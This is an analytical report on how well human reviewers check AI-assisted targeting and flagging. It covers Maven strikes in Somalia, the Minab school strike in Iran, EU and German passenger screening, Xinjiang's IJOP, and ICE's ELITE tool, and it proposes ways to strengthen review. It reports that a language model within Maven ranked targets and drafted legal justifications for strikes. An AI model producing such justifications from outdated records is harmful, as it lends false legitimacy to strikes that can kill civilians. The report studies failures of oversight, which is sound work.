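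Suppose 40 people normally live in a building. If phone activity suggests 25 percent occupancy, the system's estimate is ten people, which is below a limit of 15. But if half of the phones in the district are switched off or out of power, the true number is 20, which is above the limit. Children are even harder to count. Human Rights Watch reports that Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, for a population of about 2.3 million, so more than half of its residents had no subscription of their own.

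Sources told +972 Magazine that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure. Displacement and the destruction of most homes had also made the army's address data and home-tracking software less useful.

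## Review in US air strikes from Somalia to Iran

Most of the evidence from Gaza is officers' recollections. For American air strikes, there are also counts by outside monitors, who were recording strikes and civilian deaths for years before the Pentagon had AI software for finding targets, so researchers can compare the periods before and after. The Pentagon has also investigated one disastrous strike, on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and officials have described the findings to reporters.

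### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the Pentagon gave Project Maven's image models to forces fighting in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. In Somalia the models went to Baledogle, an air base that housed US special forces. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses its records to compare the two years before the models arrived with the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The table gives the main figures from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds deaths per strike.

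| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

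The higher toll per strike is weak evidence that targeting got worse. Roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with a little over 30 of the 153 later ones. If the true risk had not changed, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four. One or two strikes on crowded places could also have raised the average number of deaths.

Airwars works from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media posts and documents obtained by journalists, according to The Intercept (2020). Its criteria are broad. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other countries may have carried out some of the strikes it attributes to the United States.

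Official figures would be a worse basis for the comparison. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American action has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five civilian deaths. In August 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike had killed four terrorists. The Intercept later obtained the command's internal assessment, which described only two of the four men as armed. Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the strike and concluded that three of the dead, a businessman and two well-diggers, were civilians.

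A change in the rules could also explain the rise in deaths. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Until then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. According to The Nation, they also had to show that a person threatened the United States. Afterwards, membership of al-Shabaab was enough, and interagency vetting requirements were lighter. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon let lower levels of command authorise strikes. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who led US special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept that the new rules led to strikes that the command would not have carried out before.

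Shabibi names the rule change as a factor, but the change also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the two years "before" Maven include nine months under the looser rules. The Intercept counted 14 strikes in 2016 and 47 in 2018, about 3.4 times as many. If the new rules alone caused that rise, and did so immediately, the same ratio applied to Airwars' records would give about 115 strikes in the later period instead of 153. The rules would then explain a little over half of the 89 extra strikes. The remaining strikes, nearly 40, could be due to a gradual build-up, the wider use of private contractors, Maven or chance. This estimate favours the rule change as an explanation, since the 2018 count already includes any effect that Maven had. A better test would compare the nine months under the new rules but without Maven with the months that followed.

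Later years also suggest that policy strongly influences the number of strikes. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counted 48 American strikes in Somalia during Joe Biden's four years as president, when the Pentagon still had Maven, and at least 207 between Trump's return to office in January 2025 and July 2026. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries, which also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

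The software may still have had an effect. Manson writes that Maven's first models detected fewer than 30 percent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm. There is equally little evidence that it increased harm per strike, and the Pentagon has kept secret which strikes used it.

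The comparison is hard to repeat for the current campaign. Africa Command had officially counted 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

### The vehicle at Barisha

Individual strikes can show what happened after a machine detected something, although the military has disclosed very few such cases. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Manson's book, as Shabibi retells it, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the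 third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but an image model cannot determine whether the people inside are reinforcements or labourers, so the commander had to make that judgment during the raid. Officers who share Admiral Cooper's view could say that the software worked, since a truck full of armed men would have endangered the troops. The lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey, who think volume weakens review, could reply that without the alert nobody would have had to decide hurriedly about the vehicle. Public accounts do not include how long the commander had or what else he checked, so the case does not show which view is right.

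The military first publicly linked specific strikes to Maven in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the software had helped identify targets in Iraq, according to Airwars. The strikes killed up to three civilians, according to local reports. The Pentagon later admitted one death, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

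### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. The fullest account of the strike is a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on anonymous officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

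Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. The general prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, a figure The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed. Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed of these.

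The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website and a label on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

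In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database, MIDB. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence.

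The site therefore fell under the last of the four machine tasks, ranking targets already on file. Before the war, staff entered it into the Maven Smart System with many other potential targets, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to the Slovenian article, staff had a few days for work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

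Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was among them or had been listed for years.

Several human checks should have followed. Vetting by other agencies is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip that step on the first day of a campaign. Former officers told Albergotti that reviewers normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images of the site. Nobody has said publicly whether a reviewer requested one for Minab.

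The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did not review the site either. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest ways to attack it that are less dangerous to them. The Biden administration had built up this work after a 2021 drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul. Hegseth's cuts had left the teams with fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team with one instead of ten. Officials on the inquiry attributed the missing review to those cuts and to a separate decision to keep the group out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

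Before the strike, staff asked whether the target was lawful, whether they had enough intelligence and whether they had taken reasonable precautions. The answer to each was yes. Investigators found that people throughout the process were highly confident that the site was a Guard facility. That confidence seems to have all come from the same database entry. If so, each additional approval added almost no independent evidence.

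Early reports of the mistake are hard to reconcile with the later account. One person told the Washington Post in March that the building had been on file as a factory, and another said there was an arms depot target in the same area. Without the full inquiry, it is impossible to know exactly what was in the file.

### What the sources blame

Officials on the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

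Both statements can be true, since Maven may have worked as designed while staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. That would be a kind of automation bias that the West Point aircraft test could not measure. The evidence is thin, though, because the officials did not say how many staff believed Maven performed this check or which checks they skipped as a result.

The former officials who blamed human analysts when they spoke to Albergotti in March thought AI would probably not have made this error, which included missing public information about the school. That month, other officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Both groups spoke soon after the strike, before the inquiry's findings about reliance on Maven became public. Their explanation covers how the record became outdated, while the inquiry also looked at why nobody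 questioned it later.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the available reporting does not show that software independently decided to attack the school. Military Times reported that the language model Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. A justification based on an outdated entry would repeat the error as a legal argument, which a hurried lawyer might find convincing. No source reports that this happened at Minab.

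The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that it was attacking a military target, a failure that it said "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, the mission also determined that the school was "the intended point of impact", so the missiles had not missed the neighbouring base and hit the school by accident.

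Cooper had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. The mission found no evidence that anyone had used the school for military purposes. If CNN's sources are right about the ignored warnings, commanders would also find it hard to argue that they could not have known their records were old.

The Pentagon has not published its own report. In early March, a preliminary review attributed the strike to a "targeting error", according to Turse (2026) in *Pentagon Report*. Cooper then ordered a full inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, which governs fact-finding investigations ordered by commanders. A general from outside the chain of command leads the inquiry, Lawfare reports. Lawmakers say that he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent.

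In October, The Straits Times published a Bloomberg article, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which said officials intended to delay releasing the report until after the elections. Publicly, the Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site citing The Atlantic, wrote that the Pentagon had still not explained what caused the strike. Bills in both houses of Congress would force it to release the report. The Pentagon can admit large errors. In a separate report that Congress requires, it accepted that two strikes on Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, as Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes.

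### What a longer review would have found

An extra hour with the Minab file would probably not have saved the school. A reviewer would have read the same outdated entry, and The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. Catching the error required evidence from outside the file, such as a recent satellite picture or an internet search. The error had also gone uncorrected for years when there was no time pressure. These facts support Sylvia and Omand, who blame people's choices about rules, data and staffing, more than they support Woodcock and Dorsey's concern about pace.

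The pace still affected whether anybody looked outside the file. If staff had spent five minutes per target searching public sources for signs of civilian use, 1,000 targets would have taken 83 hours. That is about a day's work for ten people, but more than ten working days for the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team. Staff would also have had to disguise the searches to avoid revealing the targets. The check looks feasible even at the speed at which the war began, as long as the command had enough people to do it.

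This case gives little support to Cooper's expectation that saved time will go into judgment. Much of the work of preparing target lists shrank from hours to minutes, yet no public account describes anyone using that time to recheck old sites. Woodcock and Dorsey would expect the time to go into more targets, as it apparently did. But the administration demanded a first attack of that size, so the increase in targets also fits Omand's argument that people set the wrong rules. To choose between the two explanations, investigators would need to know whether commanders could have insisted on fuller checks and still met that demand.

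Some of the facts support using more software. An American analyst had seen that the site had changed, but the information did not reach planners because two systems were not connected. Connecting such systems is one of Maven's main purposes. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies.

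However, Maven was already combining more than 150 data inputs before the strike, and it did not alert the planners to the 2019 note. If Woodcock and Dorsey are right that a merged display like this hides its sources, a user could easily have assumed that somebody had checked an old entry against the other data. The staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records may have made that assumption.

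Minab cannot show how often the targeting process fails, because nobody has published an audit of the other targets. If it were the only error among the first 1,000 targets, the error rate would be 0.1 percent, remarkably low for a force working at that speed. But UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call another American strike that day a war crime. The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war counts the places US forces hit, whether or not they identified them correctly. Outsiders could identify the Minab school because it had a website and the missiles killed more than 100 children there. They would be much less likely to discover that an empty warehouse had been on the list by mistake.

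## Automated flags and human checks in policing, borders and immigration

Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military has published how many proposed targets its reviewers reject. For some police and border systems, official statistics or leaked documents show how many people the software flagged and how many the authorities then acted on. The ratio is a first measure of the human check's effect.

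### Air passengers in the European Union

Airlines that fly between the EU and other countries must send every passenger's booking record to a national passenger information unit 24 to 48 hours before departure. The record may include the route, travel agent, means of payment and baggage. Software compares it with databases of wanted people and objects, and with combinations of risk indicators, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose. An officer must examine each hit before the unit passes it to the police, customs or border guards.

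The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the system, covers its first two years. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25 percent of passengers. Officers in the units examined those passengers and passed on 0.04 percent of all passengers, dropping 84 percent of those flagged. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 percent and the units passed on 0.11 percent, so officers dropped 81 percent.

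Some of the errors these officers caught were easy for a person to spot, as when a passenger had the same name as a wanted man. The flagged share more than doubled between the two years, and officers still dropped about four flags in five. This is some evidence against the critics' expectation that review weakens as nominations increase, but it is limited because the Commission does not say how many officers did the work in each year.

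The Commission took the figures as proof that the system is well targeted, since it leaves nearly all travellers alone. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) used the same figures to conclude that the errors were "fairly substantial" and that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been flagged wrongly. That was true for 2018, but the share for 2019 is slightly below five in six, even after allowing for rounding. The judges also treated every dropped flag as a machine error, which assumes that the officers were always right. Nobody has published a check on the passengers whose flags officers dropped.

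### What the Court requires of reviewers

The case came from Belgium, where a human rights group had challenged the national law. The judges upheld the EU system but limited its powers to what is strictly necessary (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022). Several of those limits concern the human check.

Officers must drop a flag unless their own review raises a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Governments must write clear and objective criteria for that review, and the units must keep records of it. Authorities that later handle the case must consider the officer's finding and prefer it to the machine's where the two conflict. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to go to court, and a judge must be able to see the evidence. The Court also said the units need enough staff to do this.

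The judges ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, because nobody might be able to work out why such a program had flagged someone. That would make the officer's review pointless. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model that stays fixed after training but is too complex to explain, such as the random forest in the NSA's SKYNET programme, but the judgment leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers such models.

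EU countries have been slow to adjust. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, urged lawmakers in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) to amend their legislation as soon as possible, almost three years after the judgment. It added that authorities need facts and evidence, not just a police officer's subjective expectation, before they start screening for something.

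### Germany in 2024 and 2025

The newest national figures come from the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to questions from opposition members of parliament. In 2025 the German unit processed data on 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once. The software generated 242,427 cases from database matches and 4,615 from pattern matches. Officers reviewed all of them and passed on 100,406, or 41 percent. In 2024 officers passed on 89,982 of 214,240 cases, or 42 percent, according to the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

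German officers therefore passed on about twice the share that officers across the EU did in 2019. One likely reason is that 76,204 of the 2025 referrals concerned alerts for objects. Objects in police databases include stolen documents, and matching a document number leaves less room for error than matching a name.

Unlike the EU's figures, the German ones also show what officers did at the airport after a referral. Subtracting the referrals for objects leaves 24,202, if referrals and cases are the same unit. In 12,819 instances, or 53 percent of that number, officers found the passenger, confirmed that he or she was the person in the alert, and acted. They made 5,408 open checks, established someone's whereabouts 2,848 times, carried out 2,549 covert checks or observations, arrested 1,556 people and refused entry to 458.

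Some of the other 47 percent were not mistakes, because people sometimes book a flight and never board it, as the members of parliament who asked the questions pointed out. Officers at an airport can usually establish who a passenger is, so their checks are a far better test than any available for software that looks for members of an armed group. But they test only identity, so stopping an innocent woman whom a police force had wrongly put on a wanted list would still count as a success.

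The patterns are the part of the system most like a target profile, because they can pick out people unknown to the police. Germany had 83 of them in use in October 2025, the oldest since December 2021. They produced less than 2 percent of the year's cases, so the 41 percent almost entirely measures how well the software looks up names and objects already on file. The government does not say how many of the pattern-based cases survived review or led to an arrest.

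The workload does not seem to have weakened the human check. The unit had 93 staff in October 2025. If each worked 1,600 hours a year and only reviewed flags, they could have spent about 36 minutes on each case. The actual time was shorter because they also handled 7,120 search requests in 2025, but even nine minutes, a quarter of that estimate, would be 12 times the 45 seconds that the American officer using Maven spent on each target. The number of cases rose by 15 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the share passed on fell slightly.

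Widening the search had mixed results. Passenger numbers rose by 15 percent, while arrests rose by 2 percent, from 1,525 to 1,556. Total actions against people rose by 23 percent, mostly because of additional open checks. The EDPB had earlier told the Commission that its few success stories had to be seen in light of the mass of data processed. On the 2025 figures, the German system led to about nine arrests per million passengers.

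### One week in Xinjiang

The authorities acted on a much higher proportion of flagged people in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a mass scale. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers surveillance data on residents and flags those it rates as suspicious. *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019) is an English translation of a leaked internal bulletin. According to the bulletin, the platform notified local governments in southern Xinjiang of 24,412 suspicious people in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. After "verification and handling work", officials criminally detained 706 of them and sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for the camps. These two groups made up 67 percent of those flagged.

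The bulletin's figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, which does not quite match its total. The mismatch does not affect the overall picture, but the differences between prefectures do. Officials detained or sent to the camps 92 percent of the people on the platform's list in Hotan, 68 percent in Kashgar and 32 percent in Kezhou. The platform may have flagged different kinds of people in each place, but local officials probably also applied different standards to similar flags. Some officials may have been under pressure, because the bulletin repeats an instruction that the region should "actively and quantitatively push data to the prefectures" and follow up the results.

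A detention rate of 67 percent is not evidence that the flags were accurate or that officials checked them carefully. No court or outside body tested whether the people had done anything wrong. The remaining third were left out of the two totals, but they were not necessarily cleared, so their share is not evidence that officials caught errors. The more radical critics of targeting software, who see the criteria themselves as the main problem, worried about this situation.

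Linguists and other experts verified the leaked papers for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published them. The Chinese side replied that no such documents or orders for "so-called 'detention camps'" existed. It described the sites as vocational training centres whose trainees could go home regularly.

### ELITE and immigration arrests in Oregon

ELITE is an American immigration tool made by Palantir. Nobody has published a count of its flags or of the arrests that followed. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, a January 2026 report based on internal documents, describes what Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers see. The tool fills a map with people they might deport, opens a dossier on each one, and shows a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Some addresses come from the federal health department. Officers use the map to find places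 where many potential detainees live.

The score measures only how likely someone is to live at an address. A score of 95 does not indicate whether ICE may lawfully detain that person, but an officer who sees a high number next to a name could easily read it as a judgment on the whole file.

The best evidence on the checks comes from a lawsuit over warrantless arrests in Oregon, covered in detail by Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. In February 2026 the federal judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, ordered a preliminary injunction against such arrests. An officer had told the court that the tool ELITE was "kind of like Google Maps" and showed people with an "immigration nexus". That term could cover anyone who had ever dealt with the immigration authorities, including people who had arrived lawfully and since become citizens. According to testimony,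 the tool's leads were also, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

In one case that led to a stop and an arrest, officers went to an apartment complex in the town of Woodburn that one of them called "target rich", meaning several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. They saw a man get into a white van and ran its number plate. The registered owner was on a target list, so they followed the van without confirming who was driving.

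Each step in such a chain adds uncertainty. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 percent of the people on the list can be deported and that the owner is driving 80 percent of the time. If the two are independent, and other drivers are seldom deportable, an officer who stops a van on this basis will be right a little over half the time. The officer could raise that figure considerably by identifying the driver first, but that takes a minute or two, and the van may get away.

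The second check in Oregon was no more conclusive. An officer photographed the lead plaintiff and ran her picture through Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app. It returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her. A second search returned a different person. The judge noted that only fingerprints would have established her identity with certainty. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

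Government lawyers answered that a January 2026 memo from ICE's acting director had fixed the problem by telling agents to assess and document, for every warrantless arrest, whether the person was likely to escape. The judge doubted that the memo matched what had been happening on the street. The lawsuit is ongoing, and the injunction is based on a finding that the plaintiffs are likely to win.

The agency's public account of ELITE is much narrower. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI uses lists *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* as software that extracts addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. The department says that this saves officers time and gives them better leads. It first presumed that the use was "high-impact", a category that brings extra testing and oversight duties under federal rules, and then decided that it was not. FedScoop,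 a trade publication, noted that this was the first time Palantir had appeared in the inventory.

The entry and the testimony may both be accurate, because extracting an address is a clerical task even if officers then use the address to choose a neighbourhood to raid. But a classification based on the clerical task means the extra duties don't apply to choosing where to raid. Immigration lawyers have sued for the contracts and training material, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

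### Rules that make agreement easier

Under the EU Court's ruling, an officer needs a reason to pass a flag on and can drop it if they find none. Some software works the opposite way. In November 2024 the Guardian described a British Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, using documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button. The government said that a human remained responsible for each decision.

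Asking reviewers for reasons is sensible because it helps developers find where a tool goes wrong. But if reviewers must give reasons only when they disagree with the tool, agreeing becomes the quickest way through a pile of cases, and the data-labelling experiment suggests that people then correct fewer errors.

The Home Office had earlier defended a different tool, which sorted visa applications, by saying that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". *When is a decision automated* reports that the department promised to stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear a challenge. The distinction fails if officials expect to refuse more of the applications marked as risky, or read them more sceptically, because the sorting then influences the decision.

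Under many police rules, a face recognition match is only a lead. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 American police departments had nevertheless arrested people after a match, without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Police commonly confirm a match by showing the suspect's photograph to a witness, but this is a weak check. The software searches a very large collection for the face most like the one on camera, so an innocent person it picks will resemble the culprit, and an honest witness may well choose the same face. Evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as a phone record or a work rota, would provide an independent check.

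### Reading an override rate

The table puts together the cases in which both numbers are public.

| Setting | Flagged by software | Acted on after human check | Share acted on | What the action was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 16% | Referral to police, customs or border guards |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 19% | The same |
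| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 | 42% | The same |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 | 41% | The same |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 1,556 | 0.6% | Arrest |
| Southern Xinjiang, one week in 2017 | 24,412 people | 16,389 | 67% | Criminal detention or a camp |

The two German rows for 2025 show how much the ratio depends on what counts as action. Reviewers upheld 41 percent of the flags, but more than 99 percent of all flags led to no arrest. Neither figure measures the system's precision, because many alerts are issued only to have someone checked or located.

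Police forces that use risk scores sometimes publish an override rate, which is the share of scores that officers change. Spain's VioGén system estimates how likely a woman who has reported a violent partner is to be attacked again, and the police use the result to decide how much protection she gets. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers accept its score about 95 percent of the time. The override rate is therefore about 5 percent, which could result from either very good or very bad review.

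If a share *q* of the machine's outputs is right, and reviewers change a share *s* of the wrong ones and a share *w* of the right ones, then

override rate = (1 − *q*)*s* + *qw*

If the machine is right in 95 of 100 cases, and officers correct all five errors and change nothing else, the override rate is 5 percent and no errors remain. If the machine is right in only 65 cases, and officers correct five of the 35 errors, the override rate is still 5 percent, but 30 errors remain. Officers who changed five cases at random, without reading any, would produce the same rate.

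A high override rate is ambiguous too. EU officers dropped four flags in five, perhaps because they carefully ruled out namesakes, or perhaps because they lacked the time to confirm difficult cases. If they lacked the time, some real suspects would have flown on without being stopped. The Commission's statistics would look the same either way, because nobody re-examined the dropped flags.

Changes in the rejection rate are a little easier to interpret. If a force doubles its nominations by lowering the threshold, the share of wrong ones normally rises, so careful reviewers should reject a larger share. A flat or falling rejection rate would then be a warning sign. The German unit's stable rate is not such a sign, because the share of passengers its software flagged also stayed the same, at 0.14 percent in both years.

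## Ways to keep review effective at higher speed

Neither a rejection rate alone nor a person's approval of each target can show whether reviewers catch errors. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of military decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Researchers, lawyers and former officials have proposed many ways to strengthen human review, but few have been tried on anything like targeting.

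### Why a second check may add little

Adding another approval helps only if the second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. Suppose 50 of a command's 1,000 targets are wrong, and each check catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. The first check misses 10. If the second check is independent, it catches eight of those and misses two.

If both reviewers rely on the same stale database, and the first missed those 10 targets because of it, the second will miss them too, and all 10 will get through. If only five of the 10 errors come from the database and the rest from lapses of attention, the second check catches four and leaves six.

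At five minutes per target, the second reviewer spends 80 hours on the 960 remaining targets in every case, whether that catches eight errors, four or none. A fifth signature based on the same record would not help either, and something like this seems to have happened with the school in Minab.

### Evidence from outside the system

One proposed rule is that someone must find at least one piece of evidence from outside the database or model behind the nomination, such as a recent satellite picture, an informant's report or a public website. At Minab, finding such evidence might have taken only a few minutes, since Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, officers reportedly prepared the strike coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data without checking it against current imagery or intelligence.

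The evidence for the rule comes from cases like this one, because no experiment seems to have tested it on target files. Following the rule can take anywhere from minutes for an internet search to days for a second human source. Commanders who need targets quickly are the most likely to object. The Israeli military reportedly relaxed its source requirement for Lavender when the war in Gaza began, whereas the Gospel's software reportedly enforced one. Building the rule into the software may make the rule harder to drop under pressure.

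The rule also has to cover the original source of each report. If an allied agency repeats an American assessment, the folder gains a second document but no new evidence.

### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command has adopted part of this idea. In September 2026, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relayed a Bloomberg report that Palantir, the command and the Pentagon's Maven office had made dozens of changes to Maven. The software now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts work out whether a building has a military or a civilian use. The command also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

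The only public result is still the anonymous remark to Bloomberg that the new functions had caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many anomalies the functions found, how many of those were real errors or how many errors they missed. False alarms would also take up staff time. If the software flagged 300 of 1,000 targets and each flag took 20 minutes to resolve, staff would need 100 hours and might start clearing flags without reading them.

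The new function's usefulness also depends on its data. A program that rereads an outdated entry may find no inconsistencies, so the extra open-source material is probably the more important change. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts also want software to automatically compare entries with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

Maven cannot correct the military's main target database, so someone still has to fix a wrong entry by hand, or it may return on the next list. For this reason, some defence officials and outside experts still worry about outdated intelligence. Automation bias is also a risk. Before the strike, some staff wrongly expected Maven to flag stale records. Now that it sometimes does, they have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound.

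### A human judgment before the machine's answer

Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding a language model's answer from accountants until they have entered a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or makes people cling to their own first mistake.

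Existing results on having people judge before they see the AI's answer are not very encouraging. Participants in Holbrook's drone simulation answered first but still reversed themselves in most cases when the robot disagreed. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared five doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's evidence with six who worked alongside the AI from the start. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in both groups. The doctors who judged first then converged strongly on the AI's answers, although with so few people, differences between the groups may come from the individual doctors.

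Having a person and an AI judge each case separately seems to work better than showing the person the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared the two approaches using more than 50,000 human choices. Separate judgments, with a tiebreaker to settle disagreements, beat advice with an explanation, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. People who saw the advice could not tell good from bad well enough, and overall they used too little of it.

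However, adding a tiebreaker could improve overall accuracy and still increase the number of wrongful strikes. Suppose a machine nominates 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and each nomination counts as a yes vote. A reviewer correctly rejects 40 of the wrong targets but mistakenly rejects 95 of the 950 right ones. An equally accurate, independent tiebreaker then reviews the 135 rejected targets and restores about 86 right ones and eight wrong ones. Total mistakes fall from 105 to about 28, but the number of wrong targets on the approved list rises from 10 to 18. A force that cares most about avoiding wrongful strikes would do better to let one objection stop a target until new evidence arrives.

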